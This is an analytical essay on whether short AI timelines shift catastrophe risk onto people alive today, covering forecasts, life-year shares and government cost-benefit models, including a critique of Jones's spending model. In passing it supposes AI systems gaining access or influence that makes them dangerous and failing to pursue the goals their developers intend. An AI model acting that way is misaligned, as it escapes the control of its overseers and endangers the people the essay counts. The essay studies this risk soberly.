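# Short AI timelines and catastrophe risk borne by people alive today

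## The claim that risks are neglected because future people would bear them

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity. Examples could include a full-scale nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster with artificial intelligence (AI). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Governments spend little on preventing either. Philosophers and economists often explain this by arguing that most of the people who would lose by such an event have not been born yet and cannot vote or pay, so those in power have little reason to spend money on protecting them.

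The prospect of powerful AI casts doubt on that explanation. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and an AI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. A short timeline puts the arrival within about twenty years. If the danger comes with the technology, many of the people it threatens are alive now. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, which Jain (2026) presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. People who expect to be alive for a catastrophe have a selfish reason to help prevent it, yet prevention still receives only a small share of public budgets. Either risks were never neglected mainly because future people would bear them, or something stops people from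 acting on a danger to themselves.

### How the explanation works

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who have no part in it, as when a factory fouls the water of a town downstream. If those people are not yet born, economists call it an intergenerational externality. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so each person is tempted to let others pay. Protection from extinction is a public good because it benefits everyone alive, and it also has an intergenerational externality because it benefits everyone who comes later.

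Suppose a government could slightly lower the risk of a catastrophe a century from now. Present taxpayers would bear the whole cost, but nearly all the benefit would go to people who are not yet born. Those people cannot vote out a negligent minister, pay a firm to protect them, or offer to share the cost. Politicians and firms therefore weigh the full cost against a small part of the benefit, and they spend too little on prevention.

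Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, give a model that makes the reasoning exact. Their policymakers have a fixed budget for averting bad events and, on the interpretation the two economists adopt, care only about people now alive. Call the size of the present population U₀ and set it at 1. An event that kills a quarter of those people leaves U at 0.75, and extinction in the near term leaves it at 0. The probability of each event i falls as policymakers spend an amount mᵢ on averting it, with diminishing returns, according to some function Cᵢ(mᵢ). Where they spend something on every risk, the best division of the budget satisfies

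C′ᵢ(mᵢ) × (Uᵢ − U₀) = λ

with the same λ for every event. In words, the last dollar on each risk has to avert the same expected loss among the living. Now take a risk that would kill nobody alive today. Uᵢ equals U₀, the loss is zero, and these policymakers spend nothing on it, however many people it would kill later on. That is the intergenerational explanation in its purest form.

But the same equation cuts the other way for a danger close at hand. An event that kills everyone now alive brings the largest loss the policymakers recognise. If money lowers its probability as easily as it lowers the probability of an event that kills a quarter of the population, they should spend more on the extinction risk, and go on until the last dollar buys only a quarter as much reduction in probability. Bringing the date of extinction forward from the next century to the next decade moves the loss from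 nearly 0 to nearly 1, and no one in the model has become any less selfish. (The budget is fixed, so the model tells us about priorities among risks and nothing about how large the total should be.)

### Who has made the claim, and how strongly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the claim most clearly in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argues that existential safety is a global public good, and that even a large nation that produces some of it captures only a small portion of the value. He then imagines a world state, which would have no rival countries to wait for but would still capture only the benefits to people who currently exist. Future people would gladly pay the present generation "astronomical sums" for a little more effort, but they have no way to make the trade. The thought experiment is useful because it removes conflicts between countries and isolates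 the problem between generations.

Bostrom also attributes the neglect to other barriers, including cognitive biases, institutional incompetence, the difficulty of studying unprecedented events, and the numbness people feel about very large numbers of deaths. He finds it plausible that most of the world's population would come to favour action after reasonable deliberation, even if future people do not count as stakeholders. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that living people have too little at stake.

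The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied the argument to climate change. The present generation gets cheap energy from fossil fuels, and the worst of the damage arrives much later. *A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner 2006) cites an estimate that 17–33% of the carbon will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years. A country that favours its current citizens will therefore keep emitting. The next generation inherits the damage, but it is also tempted to keep emitting at the expense of its own successors.

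Gardiner's later paper *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* (2017) calls this behaviour buck-passing and distinguishes two forms of it. A generation can burden its successors for its own gain, or it can save itself money by failing to benefit them. Gardiner derives this from the deliberately bleak assumption that each generation cares only about what happens during its own time, and he allows that moral convictions may change the result. He claims only that buck-passing is one of the main reasons for inaction on the climate, along with the fossil fuel industry's power and institutions that represent even current people badly.

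The argument fits climate change because emitters and their victims live decades or centuries apart. If transformative AI arrived soon and caused a catastrophe, the people who build it, regulate it and vote on it would be among those killed. Even a generation that cares only about its own time, as Gardiner assumes, would therefore have strong reason to prevent the catastrophe.

Toby Ord and Richard Posner, though prominent in this literature, give the claim only limited support. The abstract of Ord's *Existential risk* (2020) attributes the neglect of existential risk to its unfamiliarity, the difficulty of assigning responsibility and the timeframes involved. Only the timeframes have much to do with future generations. Posner, a US appeals judge, wrote *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of the book, reports that he attributes the neglect partly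 to psychological, cultural and social factors that make such risks hard to think about.

Posner values the loss from extinction by asteroid at $600 trillion. He counts 6 billion deaths at $50,000 each, then doubles the total to account for future people who would never be born. The $50,000 is about a hundredth of the usual value of a life, and Parson finds Posner's reasons for it unpersuasive. Future people make up half of Posner's estimated loss, a much smaller share than Bostrom gives them.

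### Parfit's comparison

Most writers explain why future people can account for most of the loss with a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. He asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thinks the difference between 99% and 100% is far greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so a war that leaves no survivors destroys almost all of the history humanity could have had.

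In a world of 8 billion people, the war that kills 99% would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors too would add 80 million. For anyone who counts only the living, going from peace to 99% is therefore 99 times as bad as going from 99% to 100%. Bostrom calculates that at least 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. If those lives count too, killing the last 1% is over a million times as bad as killing the first 99%, and people alive today make up less than a millionth of the lives lost to extinction.

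This second count relies on the total view, on which preventing good future lives is itself a loss. On its main rival, the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count as harms or benefits. The choice between them matters more for extinction than for climate change. Both views can count the suffering that a hotter planet causes people alive in 2200. But extinction would leave nobody to suffer later, and on the person-affecting view people who never exist have lost nothing. The harm falls on those alive when the disaster strikes, including any children born between now and then.

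The intergenerational explanation can be true as a description of behaviour whatever one's ethics, since politicians may well ignore people who will never vote. But the claim that they spend too little because they ignore the unborn assumes that the unborn lose something by never existing, and people who make the claim seldom state this premise. A critic of government policy who holds a person-affecting view has to show that spending is too low even when only the living are counted.

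The public leans towards the total view only when prompted. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Most people's initial view is therefore roughly the one Parfit attributed to them, and a government that gave future people little weight would not be going against its voters' first reaction.

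Even someone who accepts the total view can doubt the million-to-one ratio. The ratio depends on humanity lasting a billion years if it survives the present danger, and David Thorstad objects that other dangers will follow. The risk of extinction would have to stay at or below one or two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, instead assumes a constant risk in each century. If that risk is 20% and the population stays at 10 billion, his formula gives about 4 trillion expected years of human life, or 40 billion lives of a hundred years each, which is about five times the present population. If the risk is 1% per century, the expected number of lives is about 120 times the present population.

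Alexandrie and Eden instead question Parfit's assumption that the survivors of the 99% war would eventually repopulate the Earth. They show that several standard population models do not predict this. In a leading economic model of how many children parents choose to have, a disaster that destroys people and all other means of production in equal proportion leaves the population permanently smaller by that proportion. A war that killed 99% of people in this way would also prevent about 99% of future people from existing, which would reverse Parfit's ranking even on the total view.

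Even if either objection is right, people alive today have only a minority of the interests at stake. Under Thorstad's pessimistic assumption, future people still have most of the expected years of life, and under Alexandrie and Eden's, they also bear most of the loss from a near-extinction. But the objections make the externality small enough that other causes of neglect could matter as much, whereas without them it would far outweigh any other cause. If the future is only five times the size of the present, the interests of people alive today are no longer negligible.

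### Three explanations that do not need the unborn

Writers on catastrophe often confuse the intergenerational explanation for neglect with free riding, misjudged probability and politicians' short terms of office. Each of these other causes can lead people to neglect a risk even when everyone it would harm is already alive.

The most similar problem is free riding among people alive today. Every country would prefer that all countries restrain some dangerous activity rather than none, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Gardiner rightly distinguishes this "global storm" from the "intergenerational storm", because countries can in principle sign an agreement with penalties for cheats, while generations that never meet cannot. Individuals free ride too. A safer world is in many people's self-interest, as Shulman and Thornley observe, but working for one is in few people's,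 because a campaigner bears much of the burden and receives very little of the benefit. A shorter timeline changes none of this. A country that expects transformative AI in ten years may be just as keen to let others pay for safety as one that expects it in a hundred.

People also tend to dismiss low probabilities, and some dangers strike them as absurd whatever the odds. Posner described an "imagination cost" in a 2005 talk at Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington. Such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously", according to RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005). A voter who does not believe in a danger will not pay to avert it, even if he would be one of its early victims.

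Electoral terms can also lead politicians to neglect risks to people alive today. A disaster that strikes once a century on average has about a 5% chance of striking during any particular five-year term, so a politician who skips the precautions saves money immediately and will probably have left office before anyone can blame them. Critics often call this short-sightedness towards future generations, even though the disaster may be only six years away. A thirty-year-old voter will probably still be alive when a danger fifteen years off arrives, but a minister who faces an election in two years has little electoral reason to prepare for it. If AI timelines are short, a catastrophe can fall within the lifetime of nearly everyone who would have to pay for prevention, but after the current terms of everyone who sets the budget.

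The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami shows these causes at work in a case where the great majority of the victims were alive while officials could still have acted. Posner reasoned a year later that if a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, the average toll is 2,500 a year, and that warning systems and public education would have cost far less than the losses they could prevent. In Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, he blames limited terms of office, the limited attention of central governments, poor countries that wait for rich ones to pay, weak or corrupt administration, and people's trouble with low probabilities. His explanation does not involve future generations. We cannot infer from one disaster how much of the neglect of extinction has the same causes, but this one does establish that governments can fail to protect their own citizens even when protection would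 be well worth its cost.

### Four predictions

If risks are neglected mainly because future people would bear them, four things should be true. The free-rider, probability and term-of-office explanations give little reason to expect most of them.

1. Spending on prevention rises as the danger nears. Each year that comes off the timeline moves more of the loss onto people who vote and pay taxes, and a government that serves only those people should respond. The comparison is fair only if the forecasts have reached the people who set budgets and they find them credible. Where that holds and spending still does not move, some other cause is holding it down.

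2. Concern rises with it. Politicians seldom act on a danger that their voters ignore, so the shift in self-interest has to show up in what people worry about. Someone who comes to expect transformative AI in ten years should worry more than someone who expects it in sixty, other things being equal. A failure here would suggest that the distance of the victims was never what kept people calm.

3. Governments fund prevention well when the people at risk are living voters. AI need not come into this at all, since floods, epidemics and earthquakes threaten present citizens and have done so for a long time. The tsunami already counts against the prediction, although several of the countries it struck were poor, and Posner himself gives weak government as a separate reason for their failure to prepare.

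4. Low spending is rational for a society that counts only its living members. The explanation holds that present people decline to pay because too little of the benefit comes back to them. A cost-benefit calculation that leaves out everyone unborn should then recommend something close to what governments already spend. Shulman and Thornley deny this for the United States. Looking at catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, they argue that the benefits to Americans alive today justify far more spending than the government now undertakes. If they are right, the shortfall has two parts. Disregard for the unborn could explain why a government stops at the level that suits the living, but it cannot explain why a government stops short of that level.

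## How much of the harm would fall on people now alive

The share of the harm that would fall on people now alive depends on when the catastrophe happens. If it happened in 2036, most of the dead would be people who are alive today, but by 2106 hardly any would be. Forecasts made in 2026 put the arrival of powerful AI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century, so an estimate of the share has to cover that whole range.

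### What forecasters expect

Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can. Far fewer concern transformative AI, so the date of AGI has to stand in for the date of transformative AI. The two need not arrive together. Firms might take years to put AGI to use, or less general systems might transform the economy before anyone builds AGI.

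*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of experts from April and May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives very roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

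The panel also rated AI on the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. To do so, AI would probably need to change society more than the industrial revolution did, yet 35% is well above the 20% chance they gave AGI by almost the same date. Part of the gap may come from comparing a mean with a median, but the experts also seem to think that AI can transform society before it passes the institute's test for AGI.

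Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026 they put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Their median was fifty years away in 2020 and has since come much closer, although both dates moved two years later in the year to February 2026. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus defines AGI poorly.

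The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has some of the shortest timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. It puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, even the group's most bullish member gave only even odds that AI could replace a research staff before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. The group's own model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4%, which is a reason both to expect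 AGI sooner and to be wary of the model.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Another year at that rate would multiply it by ten, to about seven working weeks.

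That would not amount to AGI. METR explains why in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they suit a newcomer without an experienced employee's background, and a computer can score them. Most jobs involve other people and have no such clear measure of success. The November tests included some of this less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the new evaluations designed by models useful, and that the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

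Critics have challenged both the level of the trend and its slope, and the slope matters much more for dating AGI. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate that shifts the trend by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a bigger problem. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's trend exceed the task lengths that OpenAI and Google see in their own work by factors of 33 and 41. If task lengths in real work grow at the same rate as the trend, even a gap that wide means a delay of only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much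 more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the delay will grow every year, and METR's trend will be of little use for predicting when AI will be able to do most people's jobs.

The forecasters' record gives some reason to move the expert dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The 2026 panel shows the same lag. Its median expert thought the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Experts who underestimate progress over 18 months could still be right about 2050, since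 the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest. Still, I would treat the panel's median as nearer the late end of the plausible range than the middle.

### From a date to a share

Someone who dies at 79 loses far fewer years of life than someone who dies at 9, so years of life lost are a better measure of harm than the number of deaths. If the catastrophe kills people of all ages at the same rate, the share of the harm that falls on people now alive is the total years they would still have ahead of them at the date of the catastrophe, divided by the total for everyone alive at that date.

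A simple population shows how this works. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, everyone dies at 80, and births exactly replace deaths. After T years the people alive today are between T and 80 years old, and they make up (80−T)/80 of the population. They are also older than average. They have (80−T)/2 years left on average, against 40 for the population as a whole, which is again a ratio of (80−T)/80. Multiplying the two gives

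share = ((80−T)/80)²

People now alive would bear 77% of the harm from a catastrophe 10 years away, 56% at 20 years and 39% at 30. Their share falls below half after about 23 years. A count of deaths leaves out the second ratio, so by that measure they would be the majority of victims of a catastrophe at any time in the next 40 years.

Writers on existential risk often quote the risk over a whole century. If the danger were spread evenly over the next hundred years, people now alive would bear about 27% of the expected harm, which would already give them a substantial stake in prevention. If it were concentrated ten years from now, their share would nearly triple.

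Real data give much the same answer as this crude, simple population. Shulman and Thornley used projections of the US population by age, together with life expectancies, to study a catastrophe in 2035. About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing it would go to Americans alive in 2025, compared with 77% in the simple case. In the simple case, 12.5% of today's people die of other causes within the decade, while Shulman and Thornley's figure for Americans is 6.45%. This difference has little effect on the result because most of the extra deaths are among the very old, who have few years left.

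The United Nations projects roughly 130 million births a year worldwide. Ten years of births would make up about 15% of a population of just under 9 billion. These children would have some 70 years ahead of them, compared with a little over 40 for the average person, so they would bear about a quarter of the loss. People now alive would bear the other three quarters. Their share would be lower in a country with a high birth rate, such as Nigeria, and higher in one with a low rate, such as Japan.

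### Voters, children and the unborn

The 77% of the harm that would fall on people now alive includes harm to children, who cannot vote. In the simple population, today's adults would bear 42% of the harm from a catastrophe ten years away, today's children (everyone under 18) 34%, and people not yet born 23%.

| Years until the catastrophe | Adults today | Children today | Not yet born | Deaths among people alive today |
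|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 42% | 34% | 23% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 28% | 29% | 44% | 75% |
| 30 | 16% | 23% | 61% | 62.5% |
| 40 | 8% | 17% | 75% | 50% |

*Shares of lost life-years in the simple population, with deaths in the last column. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

Adults would bear only 60% of the loss if the catastrophe came today, and less than half if it came more than about five years from now. A government that cared only about its present voters would therefore ignore most of the harm from a catastrophe in 2036, even though more than three quarters of that harm would fall on people already alive.

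Two things soften this. About half of the children's 34% belongs to those who will reach voting age within the ten years, though the oldest of them will get to vote in only two or three national elections. More importantly, children have parents and grandparents who vote. Unlike an unborn person, a six-year-old has several adults who know her and would give up a lot to keep her alive. If voters care about their own children nearly as much as themselves, the 77% is a better guide to their motives than the 42%.

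How much strictly selfish voters stand to lose would also differ sharply by age, and many older voters would lose little even on a short timeline. In the simple population, the median adult is 49 and has 31 years left. That adult would lose 21 of those years if a catastrophe came in 10 years, 11 if it came in 20, and only one if it came in 30. A voter of 70 would lose nothing from a catastrophe ten years away, while a voter of 20 would lose 50 years.

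### Allowing for uncertainty about the date

These forecasts are too spread out for a single date to represent them, but the expert panel's quartiles allow a rough average. It assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, that every year between adjacent quartiles is equally likely, and that the catastrophe comes as soon as AGI does. On these assumptions, people now alive would bear about 48% of the expected harm, split evenly between today's adults and today's children, and people not yet born would bear the rest.

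The Metaculus forecast implies a much higher share. It gives even odds of arrival by 2033, and if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the following forty years, people now alive would bear about 69% of the harm. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the share is over 95%. The share therefore ranges from about half to nearly all, depending on the forecast.

A catastrophe might not immediately follow the arrival of AGI, since AI systems could take years to gain the access or influence that would make them dangerous. A ten-year delay would cut the panel's 48% to about 33%. But AGI that arrives early may be more dangerous, because researchers will have had less time to learn how to control it. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make the AI researcher they expect in 2027 reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If arrival before 2039 were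 twice as likely to end in catastrophe as later arrival, the share of people now alive would rise from 48% to 55%.

### Why it matters what voters value

All these shares count only people who would be alive when the catastrophe struck, leaving out everyone who would have been born afterwards. On the total view those people lose too, and there are so many of them that an earlier catastrophe would hardly change how the harm is divided. People alive today have about 320 billion years of life left, at 40 years each. Even with Thorstad's pessimistic 20% risk per century, which leaves about 4 trillion expected years of life, people now alive would bear only about 6% of the loss from extinction in ten years. With a 1% risk per century, their share would be well under 1%.

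Someone who holds the total view therefore does not need short timelines to see extinction as an enormous loss. The date also makes little difference on the person-affecting view, because a child born in 2050 and killed in 2060 is harmed as much as anyone. So a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people is about equally bad whenever it comes. The date matters most to voters who care about themselves and people they know, and give little weight to strangers not yet born. The intergenerational explanation depends on most voters being like this.

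Surveys support part of this assumption. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Only 23% at first judged extinction to be uniquely bad, though most respondents thought humanity should prevent its own extinction. A larger share judged extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species, or about humanity dying out with less direct harm to anyone. The researchers concluded that people mostly focus on the immediate death and suffering, which would be terrible whether or not anyone survived.

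However, the survey did not test whether people care less about victims who have not been born yet. Someone horrified by 8 billion deaths may be just as horrified if they come in 2126, and for that person a shorter timeline makes the risk more urgent but the harm no greater. Shulman and Thornley argue that most people care only to a limited extent whether future generations exist, and that voters would reject a government that imposed heavy burdens on them for that purpose. That is plausible, but whether voters would protect people who will be born in any case is a separate question. If they are very willing to, then how far in the future the victims live never fully explained why governments spend so little.

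## What self-interest alone would justify spending

A government that cares only about people now alive still has to decide how much of their money to spend on keeping them alive. US agencies routinely make this decision for roads, factories and air pollution. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a population will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, per death avoided. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophe, as does the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Both conclude that governments should spend far more than they do, without counting anyone unborn. Shulman and Thornley's case is fairly robust, but Jones's best-known figures are much too high because his model undercounts the cost of the spending.

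### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure measures how people trade money against small risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

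Economists estimate the value of preventing a death by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying, or by observing the choices they make about risk. US agencies rely mainly on wages. Dangerous jobs pay more than safe ones, and dividing the extra pay by the extra risk of death gives a value per death. Shulman and Thornley report that the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. An agency multiplies the figure by the number of deaths it expects a rule to prevent and compares the result with the rule's cost. It also discounts later benefits. The White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to try rates of 3% and 7% a year, and at 7% a benefit ten years away counts for about half as much as one today.

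### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these estimates give a risk of about 1.85% per decade. If such a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of just under 9 billion people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

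They then estimate that a set of protective measures would cost about $320 billion over the decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of it would go to biosecurity, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Nuclear measures would get up to $10 billion, as would AI safety research and governance.

The benefit depends on an assumption that the programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by five ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose the government pays the full cost at the start and the whole benefit arrives after ten years, so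 discounting at 7% reduces the benefit to $646 billion. The 80% that goes to Americans already alive is worth about $517 billion. Per head, the programme costs about $1,200 and gives today's Americans safety worth about $1,600.

They chose these inputs to make the test hard to pass. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely than one of 0.1 points. With a 0.5-point cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit to all Americans is over 20 times the cost.

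The result is closer if one values lives as health economists do. US analysts often judge a medical treatment worthwhile if it costs less than $50,000 per year of healthy life it adds. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold out of date and calculate that at $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point cut in risk would be worth about $412 billion. Americans now alive would get about $330 billion of this, which covers the itemised costs but not the rounded $400 billion. At $50,000, the programme would not be worth its cost unless it cut the risk by considerably more than 0.1 points.

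AI accounts for only 3% of the itemised cost, so whether the whole programme is worthwhile depends mostly on biosecurity. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they prevented only outbreaks about as damaging as Covid-19. The AI spending needs a separate test. On the same harsh assumptions, spending $10 billion is worth it to Americans now alive if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000. If Ord is right about AI, that reduction is a five-hundredth of the risk AI poses over the decade.

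### The cost of a year of life

Lewis (2018) made an earlier, simpler estimate for the whole world in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He counted 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live, who would lose 247 billion years of life if humanity went extinct. He assumed that the risk of extinction over the century was 1%, spread evenly across the years, and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of one year's risk. Saving a year of life would then cost between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. That is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much of rich countries' health spending.

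The estimate applies to a single year's spending and to the population alive in that year. Lewis acknowledges that the same $1 billion spent ten years later would do less for people who exist now, because some of them will have died and people born in the meantime would not count. This objection matters a great deal over a whole century, but a short timeline answers most of it. In the simple population used earlier, people now alive would bear 27% of the harm from a danger spread evenly over a hundred years, which would raise Lewis's mean to about $34,000. If the danger is concentrated ten years from now, they would bear 77% of the harm and the mean would be about $12,000.

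The adjustment is larger for a government that counts only its own citizens. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so if the United States paid the whole bill, the mean cost would be over $200,000 per year of American life. Valuing a life at $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, gives $250,000 a year. On Lewis's assumptions, the spending would therefore be only just in the national interest, although the 1% risk per century he assumes is far below Ord's estimates.

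### Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one programme is worth its cost, while Jones asks how much a society should spend in total when it faces a single risk of extinction at a known date.

In his model one typical American stands for everyone. This person has income y and divides it between consumption c and protection x. The danger arrives after T years, and the chance that it kills everyone is δ(x), which falls as x rises. V is the value of the life that remains if it does not, and β discounts that value because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximise

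u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the welfare that consumption brings. At the best choice,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

so the last dollar spent on protection costs as much welfare in lost consumption as it gains by making survival more likely. V includes only the person's own remaining years, which is why Jones calls the problem selfish.

He also writes the condition in terms of s, the share of income that goes to protection:

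s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life, v, is about 180 times yearly consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). With a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01, which Jones considers a plausible minimum, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

A fuller answer needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk. Jones's formula is equivalent to

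δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

The risk with no spending is δ₀, which he sets at 1%. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of that risk, which he sets at half. The period T is ten years, and sT is total spending measured in years of GDP, so spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years counts as one year of GDP. The parameter ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year of GDP would eliminate, which he also sets at half. He discounts the future at 1% a year and assumes that extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly as people grow richer. He lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million because a typical 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the danger arrives.

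With these numbers, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
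| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger 5 years away | 16.9% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% |

*Jones's published results for people now alive. The next part explains why they are too high.*

When the danger is closer, society spends a larger share of GDP each year but less in total, because it has less time to spend. Total spending is about two years of GDP with 20 years' warning and less than one year of GDP with 5. The remaining risk is higher with 5 years' warning (0.78%) than with 20 (0.62%).

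Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other main assumptions widely. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending nothing was best in 33% of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it, while spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65%. Counting future people raises the average and makes spending nothing the best choice in fewer runs.

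Jones kept the main claims in the published version, a 2025 chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The abstract now refers to risk over the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade, as in the March draft, but Jones still argues that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026) reports that in January 2026 Jones put this at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, but said he could not give an exact figure.

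### A decade of spending at the price of a year

These results conflict with Jones's own assumptions. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that spending a full year's GDP in the baseline would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per American. At $10 million a life, a quarter-point cut in the risk of death is worth only $25,000, far less than it costs. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and cuts the risk by a third of a point, which is worth about $33,000.

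Jones's calculation mixes up its units. His formula for the risk includes T years of spending, but his formula for welfare deducts only one. He measures the value of a life in years of consumption, then compares it with consumption over a whole ten-year period. After ageing and discounting, a life is worth about 122 years of consumption, or about 12 such periods. Using 122 instead of 12 makes spending on protection look ten times as worthwhile as it is.

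The effect is visible in the equation that determines the best share:

(1 − ξ)^(−sT) = T × ln[1/(1 − ξ)] × φδ₀ × v × (1 − s)²

With v at 122, a share of 15.8% makes both sides equal to about 3, which reproduces Jones's baseline. The equation also reproduces his answers for 5 and 20 years. Dividing v by T puts both sides in the same units and cancels the T on the right. In the baseline, the right-hand side is then at most 0.42 and the left-hand side is at least 1, so the best choice is to spend nothing. The same is true for a danger 5 or 20 years away. The best share would also fall to zero in most of the simulations, and the rough minimum of 1.8% would become 0.18%.

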